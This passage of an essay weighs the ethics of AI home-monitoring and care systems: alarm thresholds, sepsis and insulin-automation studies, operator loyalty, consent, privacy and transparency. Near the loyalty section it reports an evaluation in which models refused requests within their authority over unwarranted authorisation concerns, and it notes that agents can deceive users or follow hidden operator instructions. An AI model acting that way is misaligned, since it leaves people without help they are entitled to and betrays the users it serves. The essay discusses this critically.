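Radar data cannot supply the figure of 200, because setting it means weighing an hour on a bathroom floor, or a death, against the indignity of strangers in the bedroom at night and the delay for another patient who needed the ambulance. Economists can put money values on some of these harms, but somebody still has to make a moral judgement about how much one person's safety should count against another's wait.

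Any threshold developers set implies a judgment about how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless call, even if they treat it as a technical setting. A system that calls once the probability of an emergency reaches 10% treats a missed emergency as nine times worse than a needless call. The two errors may also affect the company differently from the woman. The company would have reason to lower the threshold to avoid lawsuits over missed falls, and to raise it to keep annoyed customers from cancelling.

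The woman has the best claim to decide, since she would be the one lying on the floor and the crew would be walking into her bedroom. Her daughter might choose a lower threshold, partly because she would get the reassurance without the intrusion. But needless calls also burden the ambulance service, which would have over half a million to answer if 10,000 homes each made 53 a year. It seems fair for the service to limit how many needless calls an operator may generate, and for the woman to choose within that limit. She needs the options described in terms she can use, such as "about one needless visit a month, and one emergency in ten missed", rather than a slider marked "sensitivity".

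The system needs a separate threshold for each power it has. A needless order of tablets costs little if the pharmacy takes returns, so the system can order on fairly weak evidence that she is running out. It needs stronger evidence to unlock the front door, because a mistake could allow a burglary that locking the door again would not undo. If the door stays locked when she needs help, an ambulance crew can usually force it. If an unnecessary unlocking is three times as bad as making the crew break in, the system should unlock only when it is at least 75% sure that she needs help and that the people outside are the crew.

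When an act is irreversible, waiting has the extra advantage of keeping both options open, but only if the effects of waiting can be undone. For someone bleeding on the floor they can't be, so a rule of always holding back from drastic action would be wrong in her case.

### The sepsis alert

Hospitals have already faced this problem with software that monitors patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each extra hour before treatment to 4% higher mortality. Epic, which makes patient-record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

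*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked this first version against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, or 7%. With the threshold at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. The remaining 843 sepsis cases made up about 12% of the flagged stays, which is the model's positive predictive value.

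That is better than the home system's 3.5%, but many of the true alerts were of little use. The model caught only 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics promptly. Staff would have had to look into about 38 flagged stays to find one in which the alert could have sped up treatment. Positive predictive value doesn't reflect this, because it counts a true alarm the same whether or not the recipient already knew about the problem.

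Researchers usually summarise such a model's performance by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The Michigan team measured 0.63. Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

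Epic also replied that a higher threshold, with fewer false positives, would suit attending physicians and nurses (quoted in Healthcare IT News, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Epic had a point, because an interruption disrupts some staff more than others. But raising the threshold can only increase missed cases, and the model already missed two in three at a score of 6.

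Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. The new version outperformed the old one at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. But when the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis, because about 3% of all patients did.

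The score needed to catch that 60% ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different mix of false alarms and misses. The 60% also excludes some patients, because the model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients fell ill during that time. If they count as misses, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases.

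These figures count each patient once, but staff receive alerts one at a time. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, counted both ways, using 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. The second version ran silently there, so its scores couldn't influence staff.

| How the researchers counted | AUC | Share of alerts that were true | False alerts for each true one |
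|---|---|---|---|
| Once per patient | 0.86 | 14.5% | 6 |
| Every repeated prediction | 0.62 | 4% | 24 |

The per-patient method overstates the model's performance. For patients who developed sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, ignoring any false alerts earlier in their stay. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, which leaves less time for false alerts. Counting every prediction is closer to what a nurse experiences, though the result depends on how far ahead each prediction is meant to cover. The model tested was also untuned, and Tuttle and colleagues expect local tuning to improve it.

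They also tested the usual remedy for alarm fatigue, muting a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. With eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to chance. Patients who develop sepsis often trigger a false alert first, and the muting then hides the later, correct one. The same could happen in the home. If the daughter mutes the bathroom alerts for the night after a false alarm at 2:14, and her mother gets up again at five because she feels unwell, the daughter gets no alert when her mother is most likely to need help.

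None of these studies measured whether the alert saves lives, and Wong, Currey and colleagues say they didn't design theirs to do so. The accuracy figures are also harder to interpret once staff can see the alerts. The study counted a patient as having sepsis based partly on orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct.

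### Automated insulin delivery

Researchers have tested directly whether people do better when an insulin pump acts for them. Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) led a six-month trial of a Tandem Diabetes Care pump that adjusts insulin automatically. Of 168 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 14 to 71, they randomly assigned 112 to the automated system and 56 to a pump with a glucose sensor that did not control it. The main outcome was the share of time each person's glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre.

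In the automated group, that share rose from 61% to 71%, while in the control group it stayed at 59%. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gain was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day. The automated group also spent 13 fewer minutes a day with glucose below 70, so the system reduced high glucose without causing more lows. Nobody in either group had a severe low.

The trial didn't report how many of the pump's individual decisions were right, but that figure wasn't needed, because many errors are corrected before they do harm. A pump of this kind can make small adjustments, unlike a system that has to decide whether to call an ambulance. If one dose is slightly too large, the next readings show glucose falling and the pump can cut back. It can't take back insulin it has already delivered, though, and this one has a separate safety module to guard against low glucose.

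The 11-point gain also reflects how the whole system performed, including faults that an accuracy figure calculated from clean sensor data would leave out. In March 2019 the researchers found a serious software error that could wrongly stop insulin for several hours or give an unneeded dose when it restarted. They suspended automated control for 33 people for up to four weeks while they fixed the error, and they kept those weeks in the analysis. Participants also reported 137 device problems in 20,286 days of use, most often lost connections.

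The only case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood when the body lacks insulin, occurred in the automated group. A failed infusion set, the tubing that carries insulin under the skin, caused it. Even when an algorithm orders the right dose, a patient can end up in hospital if the equipment fails to deliver it.

A trial of this size is far too small to measure the risk of such rare events reliably. *Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis* (Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues, 2025) compared 7,088 young people on automated systems with 6,834 on pumps without the loop, at 250 centres in four European countries. The automated group spent more time in the target range, 64% against 52%. For every 1,000 patients a year, it had about three fewer comas from low glucose but about eight more cases of ketoacidosis, nearly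 double the rate in the other group. At those rates, we would expect one case of ketoacidosis in the automated arm of Brown and colleagues' trial and probably none in the control arm, which is what happened.

The European patients weren't randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. Evidence from randomised trials is mixed. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* (Steiman de Visser, Waraich and colleagues, 2025) pooled 11 trials and found that seven of the eight reported ketoacidosis cases were in the automated arms. Another review, *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, found no consistent excess and attributed the cases to failed infusion sets or to people not using the device as instructed. But ordinary pumps have infusion sets too, so perhaps people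 who leave their glucose to the machine are slower to notice a blockage. If so, the system as people actually use it is more dangerous in this one respect, even though the algorithm isn't at fault.

Weighing three fewer comas and better everyday control against eight more cases of ketoacidosis is like deciding how many needless ambulances are acceptable to avoid missing one fall. Most patients would probably accept the trade, especially if better training can prevent some of the ketoacidosis, as Karges and colleagues hope. The answer may differ for patients whose glucose was poorly controlled, since among them the automated group had 5.25 cases of ketoacidosis per 100 patient-years, compared with 1.53 in the other group.

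The benefit has held up outside trials. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* followed more than 9,000 users of the same Tandem system and found a gain of over 10 percentage points that lasted all year. The data came from the manufacturer and covered only people who had used the system for 12 straight months, so they leave out anyone who gave up early, whereas a trial that counts everyone it assigned would include those people.

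Newer trials have tested other patients and fuller automation. Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues (2025), in *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, assigned 319 adults to automated delivery or their usual insulin. Both groups used glucose sensors. After 13 weeks, average time in the target range had risen from 48% to 64% with automation and from 51% to 52% without it. Tandem paid for the trial. According to a commentary in ACP's *In insulin-treated T2D, automated insulin delivery reduced HbA1c without increasing hypoglycemic events* (2025), users still have to be attentive and able to troubleshoot.

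Bellini (2026) discussed in *Diabetes Dialogue* the first human results for a MiniMed algorithm that may keep glucose on target even when users don't announce their meals. The trial followed 24 adults for nine weeks, or about four patient-years. That is enough to see whether glucose stays in range but too little to measure the risk of ketoacidosis, since at the European rate we would expect fewer than 0.1 cases.

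### A trial for the home system

The home system's developer could run a similar trial. It could recruit 1,000 older people who live alone, give half of them the home system and the other half a pendant with an alarm button, and count everyone in their original group, including those who unplug the radar after a month. The main outcome would be how long people lie on the floor before someone reaches them. This would include delays caused by a missed fall, a failed telephone line, a daughter who has silenced her phone or a crew that can't get through the door, none of which appears in the 95% detection figure. The trial should also count needless visits and ask the people who received them whether they would keep the system.

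At two emergencies per home per year, a one-year trial would record about 1,000 in each group, which is plenty to compare waiting times. We would learn very little about burglaries through a door the system had unlocked. To learn more about those, the operator would have to keep counting long after the trial ended, as the European diabetes centres did.

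## Whether the system serves the person it acts for

In a trial that timed how long people lay on the floor, every quick rescue would count as a success, even one the person didn't want. The home system could detect every fall and still serve the person badly, either because it is wrong about what she wants or because it works towards what somebody else wants. Manzini and colleagues would count both as failures of alignment.

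### From behaviour to desire

Søraker and Brey (2007), in *Ambient Intelligence and Problems with Inferring Desires from Behaviour*, distinguish three ways a device can link what people do to what they want. In a pre-configured relation, the manufacturer fixes the link, as with the Clapper, a switch that turns lights on or off when someone claps. In a user-configured relation, the user sets the link, for instance by recording a voice command on a phone. In a user-adaptive relation, the device observes people's ordinary behaviour and works out the link by itself. Their example is a bedroom system imagined by Mark Weiser, who introduced the idea of ubiquitous computing. The system takes restless rolling in the morning as a sign that the sleeper will soon want coffee.

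The home system could use all three. It might call for help whenever the woman shouts "Help!", let her choose a phrase that cancels a call, and learn from months of radar readings that 40 minutes in the bathroom on a Sunday means a bath. She knows she is giving an instruction when she shouts or uses her phrase, but the system also treats her bath as an instruction, which she doesn't intend.

Inferring desires from behaviour alone is reliable only if behaviour reveals desire, as behaviourist psychologists assumed. Søraker and Brey point out that psychologists and philosophers of mind now almost all reject this assumption, because a desire leads to action only in combination with other mental states. People who want coffee will take the cup in front of them only if they believe it contains coffee and don't believe it is poisoned. Someone who takes the cup may want the coffee, want the cup itself,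 think it contains tea, or fear that a child will spill it.

Suppose the woman stops going into the kitchen after eight in the evening. She may have lost her appetite, become afraid of the step in the dark, or found out that her daughter can see when she has a late snack. The radar readings would be the same in each case, so a more accurate radar wouldn't help identify the reason.

Fall detection mostly avoids this problem, because it depends on a fact about her body, and nearly everyone with a broken hip wants help. The problem is more serious when the system has to decide whether to call someone after a minor fall, what to tell her daughter, or whether an untouched box of tablets means she forgot them or decided to stop taking them.

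Søraker and Brey describe four consequences. People will adapt to the machine by making their behaviour obvious and predictable, as they would to train a pet. If the device responds with a pleasant sound or light, the habit may carry over to the rest of their lives. A device that has adapted to one person works badly in a shared home. A television that has learned one viewer's tastes may suit that viewer less well after someone else uses it, which encourages people to watch alone. Separate profiles can help, and a heating system can use a compromise temperature. Gestures and facial expressions differ between cultures, so a device may misread people from a culture its designers didn't have in mind, or push them to behave like the people it can read.

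The ability to override the system, which designers usually offer in reply, helps little if users must correct it constantly, because the system was meant to spare them from giving instructions. Søraker and Brey add that many people can't or won't configure even a video recorder, so they will go along with whatever the device requires. In a shared home, the person who can configure the system will have the most influence over it.

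### What changes when the system can ask

Søraker and Brey expected the software behind such devices to be no more intelligent than most pets. Language models have made that expectation outdated. A home system using one could ask the woman at 2:14 whether she had fallen, and she could tell it once and for all that she sometimes kneels to look under the basin. The system still could not infer desires from behaviour alone, but it would no longer have to, because it could ask about them.

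The objection to manual override becomes much weaker, because the woman can correct the system with a sentence instead of going through a menu. She can also explain habits that the designers didn't expect, which should reduce cultural misreadings.

But an answer is also behaviour, and people give the same answer for different reasons. She may say "I'm fine" because she is, because she doesn't want to be a nuisance, or because a blow to the head has confused her. Suppose she is on the floor and there is a 30% chance that she needs help. Suppose also that 20% of people who need help say they are fine, as do 95% of people who don't need it. In 1,000 such cases, 60 of the 300 people who need help would say they were fine, and so would 665 of the 700 who don't. Her answer therefore lowers the chance that she needs help from 30% to 60 in 725, or about 8%. But a system that treats a missed emergency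 as 200 times worse than a needless call should call for help whenever the chance is above 0.5%, so it would call despite her answer.

People also adapt to a system that talks to them. If the system calls an ambulance when the woman answers hesitantly, she may learn to sound cheerful no matter what has happened, which would make her answers less reliable evidence of how she is.

Instructions go out of date, too. Brey notes that people can't predict what they will want in every future situation and that their preferences change. *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*, from the payments news site PYMNTS, reports a similar warning from scholars that an agent trained on someone's past purchases can lock them into their past preferences. A home system that has ordered someone the same soup for two years could make it slightly harder for them to notice that they are tired of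 it.

Asking the people who share a home what they want will reveal that they disagree, but not whose wishes should count. Manzini and colleagues give the example of AI assistants choosing a restaurant for several users who want different food. The stakes are higher if the woman wants the bathroom radar off while her sister is staying and her daughter wants it on.

### Whose interests the operator has reason to serve

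A system that understood the woman perfectly could use that understanding for someone else's benefit. Brey imagines a bathroom mirror that tells a man he looks tired and recommends a trip to Hawaii, at a special price if he approves it within ten minutes. He may well be tired, but a travel company has influenced the recommendation, and he is more likely to accept it because it seems to come from something that knows him.

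Companies already use AI shopping assistants to make money from users' purchases. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) cites Daydream, an AI shopping service that receives a 20% commission on sales, and Amazon's claim that its shopping assistant Rufus would add $10 billion to the company's sales in one year. Manzini and colleagues describe a user who thinks of an assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit them, but the assistant is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access. The user can't easily tell because, unlike the developer, they don't know what the assistant optimises for.

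The political theorist Russell Hardin's account of trust doesn't require companies to be kind. According to his *Internet Capital* (2004), I trust you when I am quite sure that you value our ongoing relationship enough to want it to continue. You then have a strong reason of your own to look after my interests, which Hardin calls encapsulating them in yours, though you might still let me down.

This gives the woman some reason to trust the operator, since it loses her subscription if she leaves. But it only protects her where she would notice that her interests were being neglected. Suppose she is worth $1,500 in future profit to the operator, and a pharmacy with higher prices offers the operator $10 for each order of hers it sends there. At 12 orders a year, the operator would gain $120 a year. If she would cancel on finding out, the deal is profitable for the operator as long as the chance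 that she finds out in a given year is below 8%. If her daughter compared prices twice a year, that chance would be much higher and the deal would probably lose money.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related objection to Hardin, using a different sexist employer from Potter's. This one treats the women on his staff well so that they will stay and he can keep daydreaming about them. He looks after most of their interests but ignores their interest in not being objectified, which he can do because they don't know about the daydreams. Hardin's account seems to imply that he is trustworthy, though the women would disagree if they knew. An operator is in a similar position if it keeps a customer happy mainly because her data are valuable.

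Hardin recognised limits to this kind of trust. Nobody can have such relationships with vast numbers of people, and even a good relationship can't secure very large exchanges. He doubts anyone would sell a house for 20 years of monthly payments if no court would enforce the contract. An operator that could make a fortune by selling all its customers' records, or that expected to close next year, would have little reason to protect its relationships with them.

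The relationship the operator values may also be with someone other than the user. Hospitals and insurers may want to use telecare to cut costs, and Voerman and Nickel add that it can put health ahead of a patient's other goals. An insurer that paid for both the home system and each ambulance would save money in the short run if the system called for help less often. It might also want the fall records to set her premium. Brey adds that a device might not do something its user wants because an insurer considers it too risky.

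### A legal duty of loyalty

The law deals with similar problems between people by making some of them fiduciaries, such as trustees and lawyers, who must put another person's interests first in the matters that person has entrusted to them. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies four fiduciary duties to the developers of AI assistants: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Under the duty of loyalty, a developer could not let its interest in engagement, retention or sales drive design choices that mainly subordinate the user's welfare. The home system's operator could not choose her pharmacy by the size of the commission the pharmacy pays. The duty of care would plausibly require the operator to look for falls the system missed, and the duty of candour would plausibly require it to tell her that the radar was down last night.

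A system can be helpful without being loyal, for example if it reorders a woman's tablets correctly and on time but chose the pharmacy for the commission. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that the system prompt, the instructions a company gives a language model in advance, can be secret and can conflict with what the user asks for. The woman might ask for the cheapest pharmacy while a hidden instruction tells the system to prefer a partner pharmacy.

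*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that fiduciary duty doesn't currently extend to conversational AI. It proposes that an agent with a conflict of interest should have to disclose it, remove it or refuse to serve the user, and should not share or sell information in ways that harm the user. For a continuous system, disclosure is the weakest of these remedies. The woman may read about the commission when she signs the contract, but she won't be thinking about it when the system places an order eight months later. Removing the commission would protect her even if she forgot about it.

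Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* proposes treating both the company that trains an agent's underlying model and the company that runs the agent for users as fiduciaries, especially where the stakes are high. It calls for no undisclosed conflicts of interest, which seems to allow disclosed ones. In June 2026, Senator Warner's office proposed in a draft of the *AI AGENT Act* that AI agents should owe their users a duty of loyalty, with limits on making money from user data. According to PYMNTS, the bill is a discussion draft and is not heading for a vote.

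Critics doubt that an AI agent can be loyal in the way a human agent can. *AI agent agency* argues that its loyalty is divided from the start, because the companies that train, host and provide it impose rules on it alongside the user. Undivided loyalty would mean overriding safeguards, which could turn the agent into a henchman. This is a good argument against undivided loyalty, but people rarely demand it from human fiduciaries either. A lawyer can serve a client faithfully and still refuse to help with a fraud. *AI Agents and the Law* similarly proposes loyalty except where an action would break the law. The home system should refuse to lock a carer in the house, but that limit on its loyalty doesn't justify the operator taking commissions.

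*AI agent agency* also objects that liability can't discipline a model directly. That is less of a problem for proposals that place the duty on companies, because companies respond to legal pressure. However, no company can guarantee that its model will never behave disloyally.

It is also unclear whether an AI agent has any interests to put ahead of the user's. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) found only limited, though growing, evidence that AI agents pursue self-interest, the main cause of disloyalty in human agents. It added that AI agents can still deceive and manipulate users, so a lack of self-interest doesn't make them loyal. Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, describes a proposal by the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin to treat AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and judge them by objective standards. That approach would suit the home system, because an inspector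 could establish that it regularly chose the more expensive pharmacy without deciding whether software can have a motive.

Marks recalls that more than a decade ago, Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain proposed that digital platforms should owe their users duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. Academics debated the idea at length, but it never took hold in law, which gives some reason for pessimism. Marks attributes this failure to the nature of platforms rather than to fiduciary thinking itself, so the idea may suit AI agents better.

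A duty of loyalty is also hard to apply unless someone can tell whether an agent is loyal. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* suggests independent audits and simulations in a closed test environment. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, built an early test of this kind for a Stanford project. In its 47 scenarios, models unexpectedly declined requests that were within their authority, over authorisation concerns that the scenario didn't justify. According to the Loyal Agents write-up, the pass rates describe only those scenarios. The failure still matters for the home system, because the woman could die while it waited for permission to pay for an ambulance.

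### Why surveillance rules out sound trust

The operator's loyalty also covers how it handles the information it collects. Voerman and Nickel hold that a patient can't soundly trust a service that spies on her or handles her data carelessly, because they take trust to be a willingness to rely on the service to act in ways that respect one's interests, including privacy. An operator that spies on the woman or leaves her records unprotected isn't doing what she trusts it to do, so her trust is misplaced even if she never finds out. Voerman and Nickel add that even a patient's consent to surveillance would not remove every concern about it.

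Whether this argument rules out the home system, which monitors the woman in the bathroom every minute of the day, depends on exactly what confidentiality and freedom from intrusion require. Voerman and Nickel leave this open. *Adopting trust as an ex post approach to privacy* (Asgarinia, 2024) discusses one way to draw the line, Helen Nissenbaum's view that privacy means information flows in ways that suit its social context. An ambulance crew should learn that the woman was on the bathroom floor at 2:14, but an insurer setting her premium should not. On this view, monitoring becomes surveillance when the readings go to people, or serve purposes, outside the care she agreed to.

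Asgarinia adds that privacy depends partly on accuracy. In her account, a context is private when the people who receive information can be trusted with it. They must be competent to be trusted, so any AI system they use to interpret the information must be accurate enough. Suppose the home system wrongly concludes from an unsteady walk that the woman has been drinking, and tells her daughter. That clearly wrongs the woman, but it may not be a failure of privacy. Accuracy can also make a breach worse, because an insurer with an accurate record of her falls knows more about her than one with a faulty record.

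The operator could protect her privacy by deleting the radar readings every night, but an inspector would need them to look for missed falls. The operator could instead keep them in her home for a few months and let the inspector read them with her permission.

### Visitors, carers and people who can't consent alone

The system also collects readings on people who never signed anything. A radar that can detect the woman's breathing can detect her visitors' breathing too. To unlock the door only for an ambulance crew, the system has to examine everyone who comes to the door. Giving visitors more privacy could therefore increase the risk of letting in a burglar.

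Brey points out that designers of smart objects often assume a single user who also owns the device. In a workplace, the employer usually owns it, and it tends to serve the employer's needs. The woman's home is a workplace for the carer who comes each morning. The sensor that records when the front door opens could also show that the carer left ten minutes early, which the care agency might want to know.

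The woman can't consent on the carer's behalf, and the carer's own consent may not mean much. Brey quotes the computer scientist Marc Langheinrich, who wrote that asking for consent "comes dangerously close to blackmailing" when the only alternative is not to use a building. A friend who dislikes the radar can meet the woman in a café, but a carer who refused it would lose the work. Limits on how the operator uses the readings would protect the carer better than a signed consent form. The operator could tell everyone who enters that the system is on, delete readings about other people within a day, and refuse to supply the agency with timesheets. The woman would still have a fair claim to keep a record if money went missing or a carer treated her roughly.

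Consent is harder still for someone with dementia, who may agree to the radar one day and forget the next that it is there. English law presumes that adults can make their own decisions, and doesn't treat an unwise decision as proof that they can't. It also assesses capacity separately for each decision, so a woman who can't follow the operator's data policy may still be able to decide whether she wants a sensor in her bathroom. When she can't decide, someone else, often a relative, has to decide for her (proxy consent), acting in her best interests and taking her past and present wishes into account.

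A daughter acting as proxy has her own interest in the system, which would let her sleep better and visit less. Mort, Roberts and colleagues (2013), in *Ethical implications of home telecare for older people*, studied telecare in England, Spain, the Netherlands and Norway and found that older people feared it would replace hands-on care to cut costs. The daughter probably also knows her mother best, so her interests don't disqualify her, but they are a good reason to ask a doctor or an independent advocate for a second opinion. They also limit what she can agree to. She could reasonably accept a bathroom radar because it may save her mother's life, but it is hard to see how selling the readings would benefit her mother.

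Mort and colleagues also found that people often wrongly treat installation as a one-off event. The researchers want users and carers to have a continuing say in how a system develops. Their say matters more when someone's condition is changing, so a proxy should review the decision every few months and look for signs of objection. If the mother hangs a towel over the radar every evening, she may be objecting to it or just drying the towel. This is the problem Søraker and Brey raised, and asking her may not settle it. The daughter could move the radar, or switch it off for a few evenings when she is there, and see whether her mother seems more at ease.

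### When she refuses the ambulance

Suppose the woman doesn't have dementia. Her daughter pays for the home system and wants it to call an ambulance after every fall. One evening the woman slips in the kitchen and lands sitting on the floor. The system asks whether she needs an ambulance. She says clearly that she is fine and doesn't want one. By the figures above, there is still an 8% chance she needs help.

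The daughter thinks a missed emergency is 200 times worse than a needless call, so she wants the system to call whenever the chance of an emergency is above 0.5%. Her mother, who has already had several needless visits and dreads hospital, thinks it is only four times worse, which puts her threshold at 20%. They could agree that the chance is 8% and still disagree about whether the system should call. Better sensors would resolve this disagreement only if they moved the estimate below 0.5% or above 20%.

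If Hardin's account is right, the operator will side with the daughter, because only she can cancel the subscription. A fiduciary duty could correct this, but only if it specifies whom the operator must serve. A duty to "the user" is unclear when one person chooses the settings and pays the bill while another lives with the radar. The operator of the home system should owe the duty to the person whose body and home the system monitors.

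The mother understands the risk, so she has the best claim to decide, as she did with the threshold. Voerman and Nickel quote the ethicist Schermer, who wants telecare to allow choices that may "not always be the most prudent from a medical perspective" but fit the patient's own goals.

The daughter can reply that she would have to look after her mother if an injury went untreated. That gives her a strong claim to be heard, and she is free to stop paying, but it doesn't give her authority over her mother's medical care. Her better argument is that her mother may be playing down an injury or may be too confused to judge it, so her refusal may not be reliable. To allow for this, the mother could agree with her daughter in advance that the system should call anyway if she gives a confused answer, falls again within the hour or is still on the floor after 20 minutes. If it then called against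 her wishes at the time, it would be following her earlier instruction.

On the evening of the fall, none of these conditions applies yet, so the system doesn't call an ambulance. It checks on her again after a few minutes. If she agreed beforehand, it also sends her daughter a message saying that her mother has fallen, is talking and has refused an ambulance. If she didn't agree, it sends nothing, even though the daughter pays for the system. A daughter who gets the message can phone her mother, drive over or call an ambulance herself, and the crew will ask her mother whether she wants their help.

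## Transparency: what users and inspectors need to see

People use the word "transparency" for at least four different things. Suppose a monitoring system doesn't call an ambulance after a woman's parent falls in the kitchen, and the next morning she asks the operator why. She may want to know whether the system is meant to call after every fall, why it didn't call this time, what the sensors recorded, or whether the software can tell a harmless fall from a serious one. The operator could answer only one of these questions and still call itself transparent.

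| Kind of transparency | Example in the home | Who can use it | Expectation it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of purpose and limits | "Detects falls in the bathroom but not in the garden" | The woman and her daughter | That the system is supposed to do a particular task |
| Explanation of a single decision | "No call, because she was talking and refused an ambulance" | The woman, her daughter and her doctor | That this decision fitted the facts and her wishes |
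| Records of what the system sensed and did | The readings, estimate and action for each minute | An inspector, or an expert acting for the family | That the system has performed as the operator claims |
| Access to the inner workings | The code, the trained model and its training data | Engineers and technically trained inspectors | That the system will keep performing in conditions nobody has tested |

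An operator may offer one of these without the others. Publishing all the code would be little use to the woman if the operator didn't mention that the system doesn't cover the garden. People also can't watch for the failure of a function they have never heard of. The pilots' manuals for the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, left out an automatic flight-control function.

Engineers need records of particular runs as well as the code. Durán and Pozzi describe the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how the code implements it, and how the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. If the bathroom sensor had a failing battery at 2:14, an engineer could study the algorithm and the code for a month without finding the fault, but might find it within minutes in the records from that night.

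### Information people can check

In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002) argues that publishing more information doesn't by itself give people better reasons to trust. In her view, placing trust well means judging both a claim and the people who make it, which requires some way of checking them. Someone with limited time can't check large amounts of unsorted information, so it may only make them less certain. People do better when they can trace a specific claim to its source and test whether that source is honest and reliable.

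*Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) adds that transparency only puts content in the public domain, where people with less time or knowledge often can't find it, understand it or assess it. Suppose the operator sends the woman a printout of every decision the home system made last year. At 50 lines a page, it would run to 10,512 pages, and she would understand the system no better. The sentence "This system detects falls in the bathroom" would be more useful, because her daughter can test it by lying on the bathroom floor.

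O'Neill applies the same standard to consent, which can support trust only if people can check what they are told. She also thinks the threat to trust is deception rather than secrecy. Families and doctors keep many things confidential without losing anyone's trust. By this reasoning, an operator may keep its radar design secret without wronging the woman, but it deceives her if it says it chooses the cheapest pharmacy when it chooses the one that pays a commission.

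Publicity can even make information worse. O'Neill warns that people who know their words will become public may massage the truth or write something bland. If the operator had to publish every incident note, its night staff might write "user assisted" instead of "we missed the fall for two hours".

One objection is that the test data can protect the woman even if she never reads them, because a rival company or a journalist might, and the operator knows that. O'Neill and Bardrick accept that transparency creates some incentive to meet expected standards. But O'Neill points out that people gain little from having others sort the information unless they already trust them. The test data therefore help the woman most if someone she has reason to trust has read them and can tell her the result in a sentence or two.

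Users also need to be able to act on the information. In *I hope we don't do to trust what advertising has done to love*, Alglave (2026) imagines her grandmother renewing a passport through an AI agent. The grandmother needs to understand how far the renewal has got, be able to show that she was the one who applied, and have a practical way to challenge a rejection. For the woman at home, an explanation of why the system ordered extra tablets is much more useful if she can also cancel the order.

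### Believing a system nobody can follow

Even experts with full access to a system's inner workings may be unable to check them. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter for justifying its result. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, point out that a person may lack this knowledge either because they have no access to the steps or because they have access but can't check them all. Suppose the fall detector performs a million multiplications for each decision. An inspector who checked one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would need about eleven and a half days to check one decision.

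People who want explanations can reply that users need only the steps that made a difference. Durán and Pozzi discuss a tool by Datta, Sen and Zick that measures how much each input influences a program's output. In one example, a program classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 have low incomes. The tool attributed the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, although someone might have suspected that the program had penalised him for his country of origin.

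That is useful to know, but Durán and Pozzi have two objections to relying on such tools. The first is a regress. The explaining tool is itself a program that may be biased or leave out something important, and so is any tool used to check it. The second is that knowing how a program reached an answer doesn't establish that the answer is right. A program may classify a mole as melanoma because it is asymmetrical and more than 6 millimetres across, but a patient who knows this still doesn't know whether the mole is cancerous.

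Durán and Formanek instead propose computational reliabilism, the view that a person is justified in believing a result if it comes from a computational process that reliably produces true results, even if nobody can follow the process. They adapt the idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who compared a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from an unreliable machine is luck, but a reliable machine that makes one good cup will probably make another, and the drinker doesn't need to know how it works.

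But people do need some reason to think that the machine is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly carries out the model its designers had in mind. Validation checks that the results match the real world, for example by comparing the home system's alarms with actual falls.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models give the same result. Durán and Formanek cite two very different simulations of how an epidemic would spread in Italy.
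- The history of successes and failures with similar methods.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak on its own because an expert's judgement may be idiosyncratic.

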